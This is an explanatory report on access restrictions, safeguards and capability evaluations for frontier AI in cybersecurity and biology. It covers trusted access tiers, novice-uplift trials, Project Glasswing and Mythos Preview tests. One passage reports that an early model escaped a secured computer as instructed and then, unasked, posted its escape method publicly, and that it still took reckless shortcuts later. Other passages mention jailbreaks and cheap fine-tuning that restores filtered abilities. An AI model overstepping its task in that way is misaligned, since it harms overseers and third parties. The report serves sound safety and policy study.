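Results from Project Glasswing, an actual access programme, are more encouraging. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws its members disclosed. The National Academies think that, with sustained investment and coordination, AI could put defenders in a stronger position in the long run. If so, access limits would only need to protect people during the transition, and a few months of lead time might be worth having.

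### What lead time is worth

How much those months help depends on what defenders do with them. Suppose a new model can find N flaws in the world's software, and attackers will have an equally good model in T months. Defenders with early access can fix a share c of those flaws, and each month they fix a share r of the fixable ones that remain.

The flaws outside their reach, N(1 − c), remain however long they have. Of the flaws within their reach, a share 1 − r is left after one month, (1 − r)² after two months and (1 − r)^T after T months. Adding the two groups together gives the number left when attackers catch up:

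Flaws left = N[1 − c + c(1 − r)^T]

The table uses N = 1,000. None of its figures is a measurement, although the 2026 access programmes have since produced some data on patching and lead times.

| Share defenders can fix (c) | Fixed each month (r) | Lead time in months (T) | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 9 | 387 |
| 40% | 10% | 9 | 755 |
| 100% | 1% | 9 | 914 |
| 100% | 10% | 3 | 729 |
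| 40% | 10% | 18 | 660 |
| 80% | 10% | 9 | 510 |

Lead time helps little if defenders patch slowly. If they fix 1% of the remaining flaws each month, they would remove only 86 of the 1,000 in nine months and need almost eight years to get down to 387. A window of about 90 days would leave 729 flaws even if defenders could reach all of them and fixed 10% a month.

Coverage, the share of flaws that admitted defenders can fix, matters just as much. If it is only 40%, 600 flaws will remain no matter how long the restriction lasts. Doubling the lead time from nine months to 18 removes another 95 flaws, while doubling coverage to 80% and keeping the lead time at nine months removes another 245. This is a good argument for admitting keystone defenders first, since a few companies maintain software that almost everyone uses. But a flaw counts as fixed here only once users have installed the patch,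 and many of those users are trailing-edge organisations.

Coverage also depends on whether the defenders' model finds every flaw that the attackers' model will. Withers raises this as an open question, because human researchers often find flaws that better researchers have missed. If models differ in the same way, attackers with a weaker model may find flaws that defenders missed. In the PHP case, Wiz and OpenAI each reported further ways to attack after Calif reported the first.

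The formula assumes that patching starts on the day defenders get access. In practice, defenders have to learn to use the model, check its findings and test the repairs. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the decision to withhold an open-weight model, therefore asks developers to consider the time between getting a model and having working protection. Attackers face delays too, because they must choose a target, get in and avoid detection. Comparing two models' test scores does not measure either side's delays.

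The example also ignores that attackers may already know some of the flaws and can use them during the lead time. It leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding, perhaps faster now that AI helps them write more code. And the formula counts every flaw equally, although one like those in PHP matters more than hundreds of minor bugs. If defenders fix the worst flaws first, the danger will fall faster than the number of flaws.

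The largest omission is the patching that excluded defenders would have done under open release. Suppose they too would have fixed 10% of their flaws each month. After nine months of open release, 387 flaws would be left, compared with 755 if only the defenders responsible for 40% of the flaws had access. But under open release, attackers would also have had the model for all nine months.

One way to compare the two policies is to add up the flaws that attackers could find with the model each month, counting one flaw open for one month as one flaw-month. Open release produces 1,000 flaw-months in the first month, 900 in the second and about 10,000 in total over the long run. The restriction produces none during the lead time. If everyone else gets the model when attackers do, it produces about 7,550 after that, which makes it the better policy in this example.

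*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more elaborate game-theory model. Releasing an AI model to defenders first gave the best results for both the defenders and the AI company across the range of assumptions tested. The calibration uses real vulnerability data, but its capability estimates come from language models, so the result depends on how accurate those estimates are. The paper also lists three conditions under which coordinated disclosure works, all of which AI makes harder to meet: attackers do not yet know the flaw, patching is faster than independent rediscovery, and working back from a patch to an exploit takes long enough for users to update.

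The result changes if access stays closed after attackers catch up. In the invented example, the 600 flaws belonging to excluded defenders would stay open, and after about 14 months the restriction would have exposed people to more flaw-months than open release. A developer can avoid this offensive overhang only by widening access before attackers get a comparable model or soon after.

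## 2025: biology becomes the first restricted research field

In May 2025, the same month IAPS published its proposals for cyber defenders, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new safeguards against its use for biological weapons. In July, OpenAI added similar safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run programs. Neither company put comparable limits on cyber abilities at the time.

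Biology was restricted first partly because the models were closer to expert level there than in cybersecurity. In OpenAI's July tests, every model beat the average human score on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, but none could break into a simulated online shop's network, even with a rough plan to follow. A pandemic would also be harder to stop than most cyberattacks. By August 2026, OpenAI was treating its main models as highly capable in both fields.

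### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote for itself, requires stronger protections when a model's dangerous abilities reach set thresholds. A model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or use such a weapon. The company must then apply a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.

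*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it acted as a precaution. Anthropic also wanted practice with the safeguards before a later model clearly needed them, and it kept the option of removing them.

Some of the evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use a version of Opus 4 without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported in the model's system card, the document that describes its tests, that people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. Every participant still made critical errors.

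Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and one of 5 or more a significant added risk. Opus 4's ratio was acceptable but too close to 2.8 for the company to be confident. With groups this small, a few stronger participants could have pushed the ratio over 2.8. Opus 4 also scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two automated virology tasks. Anthropic considered a score below 0.5 on these tasks reassuring and one above 0.8 a sign that the model needed ASL-3.

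Under ASL-3, safety classifiers screen the model's use, at first only for content related to biological weapons. Anthropic also looks for misuse in past conversations, pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, and retrains the classifiers to block those jailbreaks. Making a weapon takes many difficult steps, so the safeguards focus on long series of questions and are not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up.

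ASL-3 also protects the model's files from theft. Anthropic lists more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the files. The company also limits how fast data can leave its servers, so a thief would need a long time to copy such large files and staff would have a better chance of noticing.

Organisations could get exemptions from some of the classifiers. Anthropic checked that each organisation was legitimate, had basic security and had previously followed Anthropic's rules, and it continued to monitor them. This was an early trusted access programme for biology, open only to organisations that already had a relationship with the company.

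### OpenAI's "High" classification

OpenAI's equivalent rules, its Preparedness Framework, class a model as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. Earlier models had already come close to the threshold, and OpenAI worried that a series of small improvements could push a model past it without any one looking important.

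The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, gave the agent ten questions that depended on finding obscure publications. It answered four, while an earlier model, o3, averaged 1.5. It did no better than o3 on hard virology questions. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours testing a version that had no safeguards. They thought it would be most useful to graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. The agent also made mistakes that could lead a moderately experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

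OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all help with weapons and to give only general answers to "high-risk dual-use" questions. This category covers requests for practical help with designing, altering or growing viruses and other self-replicating biological agents, even for vaccine research. Two automated monitors also check every conversation, one to identify biology content and the other to flag whether it is dangerous. OpenAI can ban users and may report extreme cases to the police.

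On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second monitor caught about 84% of the content it should have blocked, and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. Ordinary users would see fewer mistakes. But the test counted blocking a vaccine researcher's practical question as a correct decision, so the 35% leaves out some of the legitimate research questions the monitor would block.

The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI patched all of them. The institute had inside information that an ordinary attacker would not have. *Risky Business*, an assessment from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence, but left open whether OpenAI's framework would both prevent misuse and support useful research.

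OpenAI gave the same classification to the reasoning version of GPT-5. The company was also building a trusted access programme that would give vetted biodefence and life science customers detailed answers to dual-use questions but still block help with weapons. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which vets biology researchers, followed in late 2026.

### How much do models help a novice?

Developers rely heavily on question tests, which are quick to run. The best known in this field is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 279 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. To get a question right, a person or model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Expert virologists averaged about 22%. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of them on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models.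 The test measures knowledge relevant to misuse, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

A model that answers an expert's question well may be much less useful to a beginner. Two studies published in February 2026 tested this with people. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices written questions and computer tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put novices in a laboratory. Here are some of their results next to those from the developers' own trials:

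| Trial | Task | People | Safeguards | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Written plan, up to two days | Groups of 8–10 | Removed | 25% ± 13 | 63% ± 13 |
| OpenAI, quiz A | Written answers, one hour | 38 without AI, 48 with | On | 44.7% ± 4.3 | 50.5% ± 7.9 |
| OpenAI, quiz B | Written answers, one hour | 48 without AI, 33 with | On | 37.8% ± 7.4 | 36.9% ± 9.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | VCT questions | 10, each working both ways | On | 5.1% | 27.7% |
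| Hong and colleagues | Core laboratory tasks, eight weeks | 76 without AI, 77 with | Classifiers off | 6.6% finished | 5.2% finished |

OpenAI's trial is the hardest to compare with the others, because it tested the model together with its safeguards. A low score could be due to the model's limited knowledge or to the safeguards. OpenAI also designed the trial to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a moderate one.

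Zhang and colleagues found the clearest benefit. Across eight sets of tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. It multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Only ten novices did the written tests. Another 47 people did the programming tasks, usually one each.

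AI gave no clear benefit on one of those programming tasks, for which all participants received the key scientific paper. Those without AI scored 58% and those with it 53%. Much of a model's benefit to novices may therefore come from finding the right source. However, the result is less reliable because the organisers left out part of the instructions.

About 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. This is a poor result for the safeguards of the time, but it is weak evidence about ASL-3 because only 11% of participants used Opus 4.

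### Results from the laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest of its kind. Earlier public trials of hands-on laboratory work were short or had at most ten participants. The non-profit Active Site ran the Hong trial between June and August 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they made was harmless. Participants got no written procedures and had to work out which materials to use.

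Only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large drop to more than a doubling.

The trial was less informative than planned because so few people succeeded. Its organisers had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents predicted rates of 12% and 27%, which were also too high.

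AI seems to have helped with some of the earlier work. In cell culture, the routine skill of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059, just short of statistical significance). For 21 of the 22 steps that the organisers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was also higher in the AI group. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely interpretation is a modest benefit, but they chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

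Several things may explain why models do well on tests but help little in a laboratory. Experts write the test questions with the right technical terms and relevant details, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and the AI group requested the right ones about as often as the control group.

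Many laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The novices may also have used the models badly, as 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so it is unclear how much practice would have helped. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them.

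The laboratory trial was easier than a real attempt in one way, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain any materials. But the models it used are now more than a year old, and later ones may help novices more. It also tested only novices, whereas OpenAI's experts thought the agent would be most useful to people with some training.

On this evidence, the models of mid-2025 were probably not turning many novices into capable virologists, so the restrictions made more sense as preparation for stronger models than as a response to proven danger. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the laboratory work ended, by which time companies had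 released newer models. GovAI recommends running such trials every six months and starting to design trials for experts.

### Specialised biological design models

Chatbot safeguards do not cover specialised biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use these models to predict the effects of mutations or design new proteins, abilities that could also help someone modify a pathogen. Most are open-weight, so their developers cannot vet users or block requests. They are also much smaller than the leading chatbots, which makes them cheaper to train and alter.

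Developers have therefore tried to keep dangerous abilities out of the models. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins. Both models did poorly on tasks involving the missing viruses.

A user can undo much of this by training the model further. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that Evo 2 could quickly regain some of the excluded abilities. Recovery was harder when the extra training covered only more distant relatives of the virus in question.

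That study could not compare Evo 2 with a copy trained without the exclusion. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained their own protein models with and without viral data, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, those trained without viral data improved only 36% as much as the others on viral mutations (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), but 99% as much on other proteins.

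However, further training on the missing data restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The $80 leaves out the work of finding suitable data, though most of the data is public. Maiwald and colleagues tested only one type of model and trained each version once. Their tests scored predictions about proteins, and nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate the risk of harm from such scores.

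Excluding data from one model also achieves little if another model was already trained on it. ESM-2, one of the most widely used protein models, is openly available, and its training data included data from viruses. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it may also be necessary to control access to the models or to control the data required to retrain them.

### Graded controls on data and tools

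In Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, the proposal is to sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | Data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species or escape detection |
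| 3 | Data on what makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment |
| 4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms |

Level 0 would have no restrictions, and each higher level would have stricter controls. The proposal focuses on new data, since withdrawing data that is already public would be very difficult. It would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing can save lives.

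For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest trusted research environments. A vetted scientist sends code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results may leave. Health researchers in England already use such a system, OpenSAFELY, to study patient records. Training a large AI model would need far more computing power than most such systems have, and the operator would have to stop users from removing a model trained on the most hazardous data.

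The proposal assumes that a model needs data on a given kind of virus to become good at working with it. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this: removing certain virus families mostly affected the model's performance on those families. But Wei and colleagues found that training on closely related species could make up for a missing one. Restricting data on individual species would therefore be a weak control, while restricting whole families would affect more legitimate research. The levels also give most weight to experimental data on what viruses do, yet some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if this approach works widely.

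Developers could instead host the strongest design tools and vet their users, as they do with chatbots. Maiwald and colleagues describe a newer training method that would make this easier. It confines dual-use knowledge to one part of a model, so that the developer can remove that part from the public version and keep it in a version for trusted users. Managed access would have less effect on the smaller models, because other groups can train their own on public data. It would also take away scientists' freedom to adapt the tools themselves.

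## February to May 2026: verified tiers at OpenAI and invited partners at Anthropic

In July 2025 none of OpenAI's models could break into a simulated online shop's network. By February 2026 the company thought its newest model, GPT-5.3-Codex, needed restrictions. The programming model, released on 5 February, was the first to reach "High" for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. As with biology, OpenAI acted as a precaution. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

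OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) admits that earlier restrictions had got in the way of honest work. The company also expected other developers to offer similar abilities soon, some in open-weight models. It therefore started a trusted access programme that takes account of who is asking, instead of making the model refuse more security questions. Two months later Anthropic offered a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations it had chosen.

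### How OpenAI vets its users

GPT-5.3-Codex had the same basic safeguards for everyone. OpenAI trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing passwords, and classifiers watched for suspicious activity. The company warned that these measures might interrupt legitimate security work. Users who needed fewer interruptions had three routes into Trusted Access for Cyber, which daily.dev's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* summarises:

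- Individuals verify their identity online.
- Companies request access for a whole team, through their OpenAI representative.
- Researchers who need a more capable or more permissive model can ask to join an invitation-only group.

Approved users still had to follow OpenAI's rules, which forbid stealing data, making or spreading malware, and testing systems without permission. The company also offered $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

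An identity check shows who someone is, which is weak evidence of what they intend to do. A criminal with a genuine passport and no record could pass it. The check is more useful after someone misuses the model, because OpenAI knows whom to ban or report, and a banned user needs a new identity, not just a new email address, to return.

On 14 April OpenAI announced it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. It also added higher levels of access for users willing to prove that they work in security. The highest level came with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse security work less often. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), its new abilities include binary reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Analysts need this to study malware, and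 attackers can use it to look for flaws in commercial software. At first, OpenAI gave the model only to vetted security companies, other organisations and researchers.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI made the change partly on principle, writing in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria that software could eventually apply, so that a small firm would have the same chance of access as a large one. However, OpenAI was still choosing who could use its most permissive model.

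### Three levels and three kinds of answer

GPT-5.5 came out in late April, and on 7 May OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. There were now three levels of access to the same generation of model, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out:

| Level | Safeguards | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
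| GPT-5.5 (default) | Standard | General work and programming |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Fewer refusals for verified defenders | Reviewing code, sorting vulnerability reports, analysing malware, checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Fewest refusals, with stronger checks on the customer and the account | Attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to test it |

OpenAI illustrated the difference with two requests. The first is for a demonstration exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, so that a defender can check that a fix works. The default model either blocks the request and mentions the trusted access programme, or declines to write the exploit and offers to help find outdated versions and detect attacks. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

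The second request is to run that exploit against a named live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines and offers to check which of the user's own systems are exposed. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack tool and tests it on the practice server.

The second request does not show that the website's owner has agreed to the test, so OpenAI relies on vetting the customer, agreeing on permitted uses and monitoring for misuse. It acknowledges that to widen access, it would need more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether they have permission.

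At the middle level, OpenAI still blocks requests to steal passwords, hide from defenders, keep access to a system after breaking in, deploy malware or attack other people's systems. The company expects this level to be enough for most defenders, and recommends GPT-5.5-Cyber only when authorised work still runs into refusals.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more skilled, and did not expect it to score higher on every security test. Most of the skill is therefore already in the public model, behind safeguards, and anyone who could jailbreak that model would not need to pass an identity check. The whole design depends on whether OpenAI was right to argue in April that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for broad release of its current models.

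From 1 June, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to turn on stronger account protection against phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password. An organisation could instead confirm that its own login system had such protection.

### Uses that OpenAI cannot observe

OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access to its permissive models for business customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not keep their requests or the model's answers. It said it might also limit access through other companies' platforms, where it may know little about the user, the systems involved or the purpose of a request.

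A company that trusts a customer to write exploits with its model needs some way to notice if the customer starts attacking strangers. Security teams that don't want an AI company to store their requests may therefore have to choose between privacy and the model that would help them most.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, after staff spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had never taken this precaution before. Because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting zero-days, the company announced on 7 April that it did not plan to make the model generally available.

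Anthropic's system card for the model says that this was not required by the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had triggered the biology safeguards in 2025. The company made a separate judgement, so outsiders could not check that judgement against the policy's thresholds.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning by comparing AI models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as some people had feared, but they later became a standard tool for defenders. Anthropic's researchers expect AI to follow the same path, with attackers possibly ahead for a while if developers release models carelessly. Anthropic gave defenders the model first to try to shorten that period.

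In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers wrote that they were concerned about the model's ability to find flaws, but worried most about its ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine these into complete attacks. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to do this. The ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, so other developers who make similar improvements may get it too.

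### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, so roughly 50 had it before the June expansion.

Members could use the model only for defence. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code, test finished programs without seeing their source code, secure employees' devices, and attack their own systems to find weaknesses. They agreed to share with each other what they learned, as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

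Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Anthropic also gave $2.5 million to open-source security groups through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

Anthropic monitored members' requests with classifiers that sort them into three groups. The first covers uses that are almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm. The second covers work such as developing exploits, which has some honest uses but could cause serious harm. The third covers common tasks such as looking for vulnerabilities. The classifiers did not block any of these for members. Anthropic planned to block the first group and, in most cases, the second in a public model with strong cyber abilities.

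Members also had to consider the model's own behaviour, which was a risk even for a power company with a perfect security record. In one test, a tester told an early version to break out of a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several public websites. Anthropic said that the final version behaved much better but still took reckless shortcuts at times, and urged members not to use it where a reckless action could cause damage that is hard to reverse.

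### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's best public model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 250 attempts at the same task, five for each of 50 types of crash. It wrote 181 working exploits and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

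The test was easier than attacking a real browser because it left out Firefox's sandbox, which keeps a successful attack from reaching the rest of the computer, and other layers of protection. Almost every successful attempt also used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model started from. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts, but full control in only 4.4%, according to hugobowne's *Firefox 147*, which transcribed the figures from the system card's chart. Opus 4.6 gained partial control in 7.6% and full control in almost none. Mythos Preview was far ahead with or without the two flaws, but its rate of full control depended heavily on having an easy flaw available.

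In a broader test, Anthropic ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data, across about a thousand open-source projects. It rated the worst crash from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 caused one crash at level 3 and nothing worse. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten separate, fully patched targets.

To search for new flaws, researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, and separate copies then worked through the most promising files. Each copy ran the program to check suspected bugs and, if it found one, wrote a report with a demonstration. A final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

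A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old bug. The run that found that bug cost under $50, but no one could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. This is a form of uplift, although Anthropic did not measure it in a trial.

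Outsiders could not easily check the claim that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them by 7 April and Anthropic could not safely describe the rest. For some of these, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document that lets anyone confirm later that the document has not changed. The hash proves that the document existed by that date, but not that the flaw was serious. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Anthropic extrapolated the total number of serious flaws from that sample.

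Older tests had become too easy to measure how large the advance was. Mythos Preview solved all 35 security puzzles Anthropic took from Cybench, a public test, in every attempt. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 0.83, against 0.67 for Opus 4.6.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had no product to sell, tested Claude Mythos Preview. Its shorter tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

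AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, ending with control of the entire network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. Opus 4.6 was next, averaging 16.

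The model could use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt, and was still improving when it reached that limit. At Anthropic's prices for members, 100 million tokens would cost from $2,500 if the model only read them to $12,500 if it wrote them all, before any discounts. A criminal group could easily afford this if it had access to the model.

The model failed on Cooling Tower, a range that imitates industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers in that network, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models on The Last Ones could easily be chance.

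These networks are much easier targets than a well-run company's. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker has to obtain first. No defenders are watching, common security tools are missing, and the model isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, and that nobody could yet say whether it would succeed against good defences. In another outside test, which Anthropic described in the system card, the model failed to find any new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches.

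Many organisations with old software and few security staff have weakly defended networks, however, so the finding was worrying even with these limitations.

### Could cheaper models do the same?

Withholding Mythos Preview would give defenders little lead time if older or smaller models could already do what it did. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* makes the best-known case that they could. Fort works at AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws and so competes with Anthropic's programme. AISLE gave eight small or cheap models the code containing two of Anthropic's showcase flaws. All eight found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including the smallest model, which cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one model fully explained the subtler OpenBSD bug.

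AISLE helped the models by picking out the relevant code beforehand, which is a large part of the work in a system with hundreds of thousands of files. The OpenBSD question also told them which part of the code's arithmetic to consider. Prompted by a reader, AISLE later tested six of the models on the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one model recognised every time that the flaw was gone, and three reported a flaw every time, which would waste hours of a maintainer's time on false alarms.

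Fort acknowledges most of this, and writes that the experiments do not show that open models can find and exploit such a flaw from start to finish. Many people who cited the work claimed more than Fort did, as a penetration tester (someone paid to attack systems to test them) complains in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*. The essay describes a stricter test by Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning tools. Semgrep gave several models the right files but no hints about the two flaws, and none of the models identified either flaw. They mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed out the right function.

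Later attempts were more successful. AISLE's *System Over Model* reported that a simple scanning program using small models had repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look. Clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* ran that program on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, so a single scan may not be enough. In August, APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) reported similar discoveries using ordinary commercial models and a carefully designed workflow. People looking for a flaw that Anthropic has already announced do have an advantage, because they know it exists and can tell when they have found it.

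Sceptics also often cite curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, called the model's launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". But curl is among the most heavily checked programs, and several AI tools had already searched it. Mozilla credited the model with finding 271 of the 423 security flaws it fixed in April in Firefox, a much larger program.

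In June, the research group Epoch AI weighed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure the ability to write exploits. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some people had concluded that the two models were equal because they used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to members. Others had concluded this from tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. On ExploitBench, a harder test with 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, Mythos Preview took full control using 16 to 18 of the flaws, and GPT-5.5 using one or two.

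The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Members reported many more flaws after April, but they also had up to $100 million of free computing, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. XBOW, a security company that tested Mythos Preview, found it substantially better than earlier models at spotting possible flaws in source code, but judged that the cheaper GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most work. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

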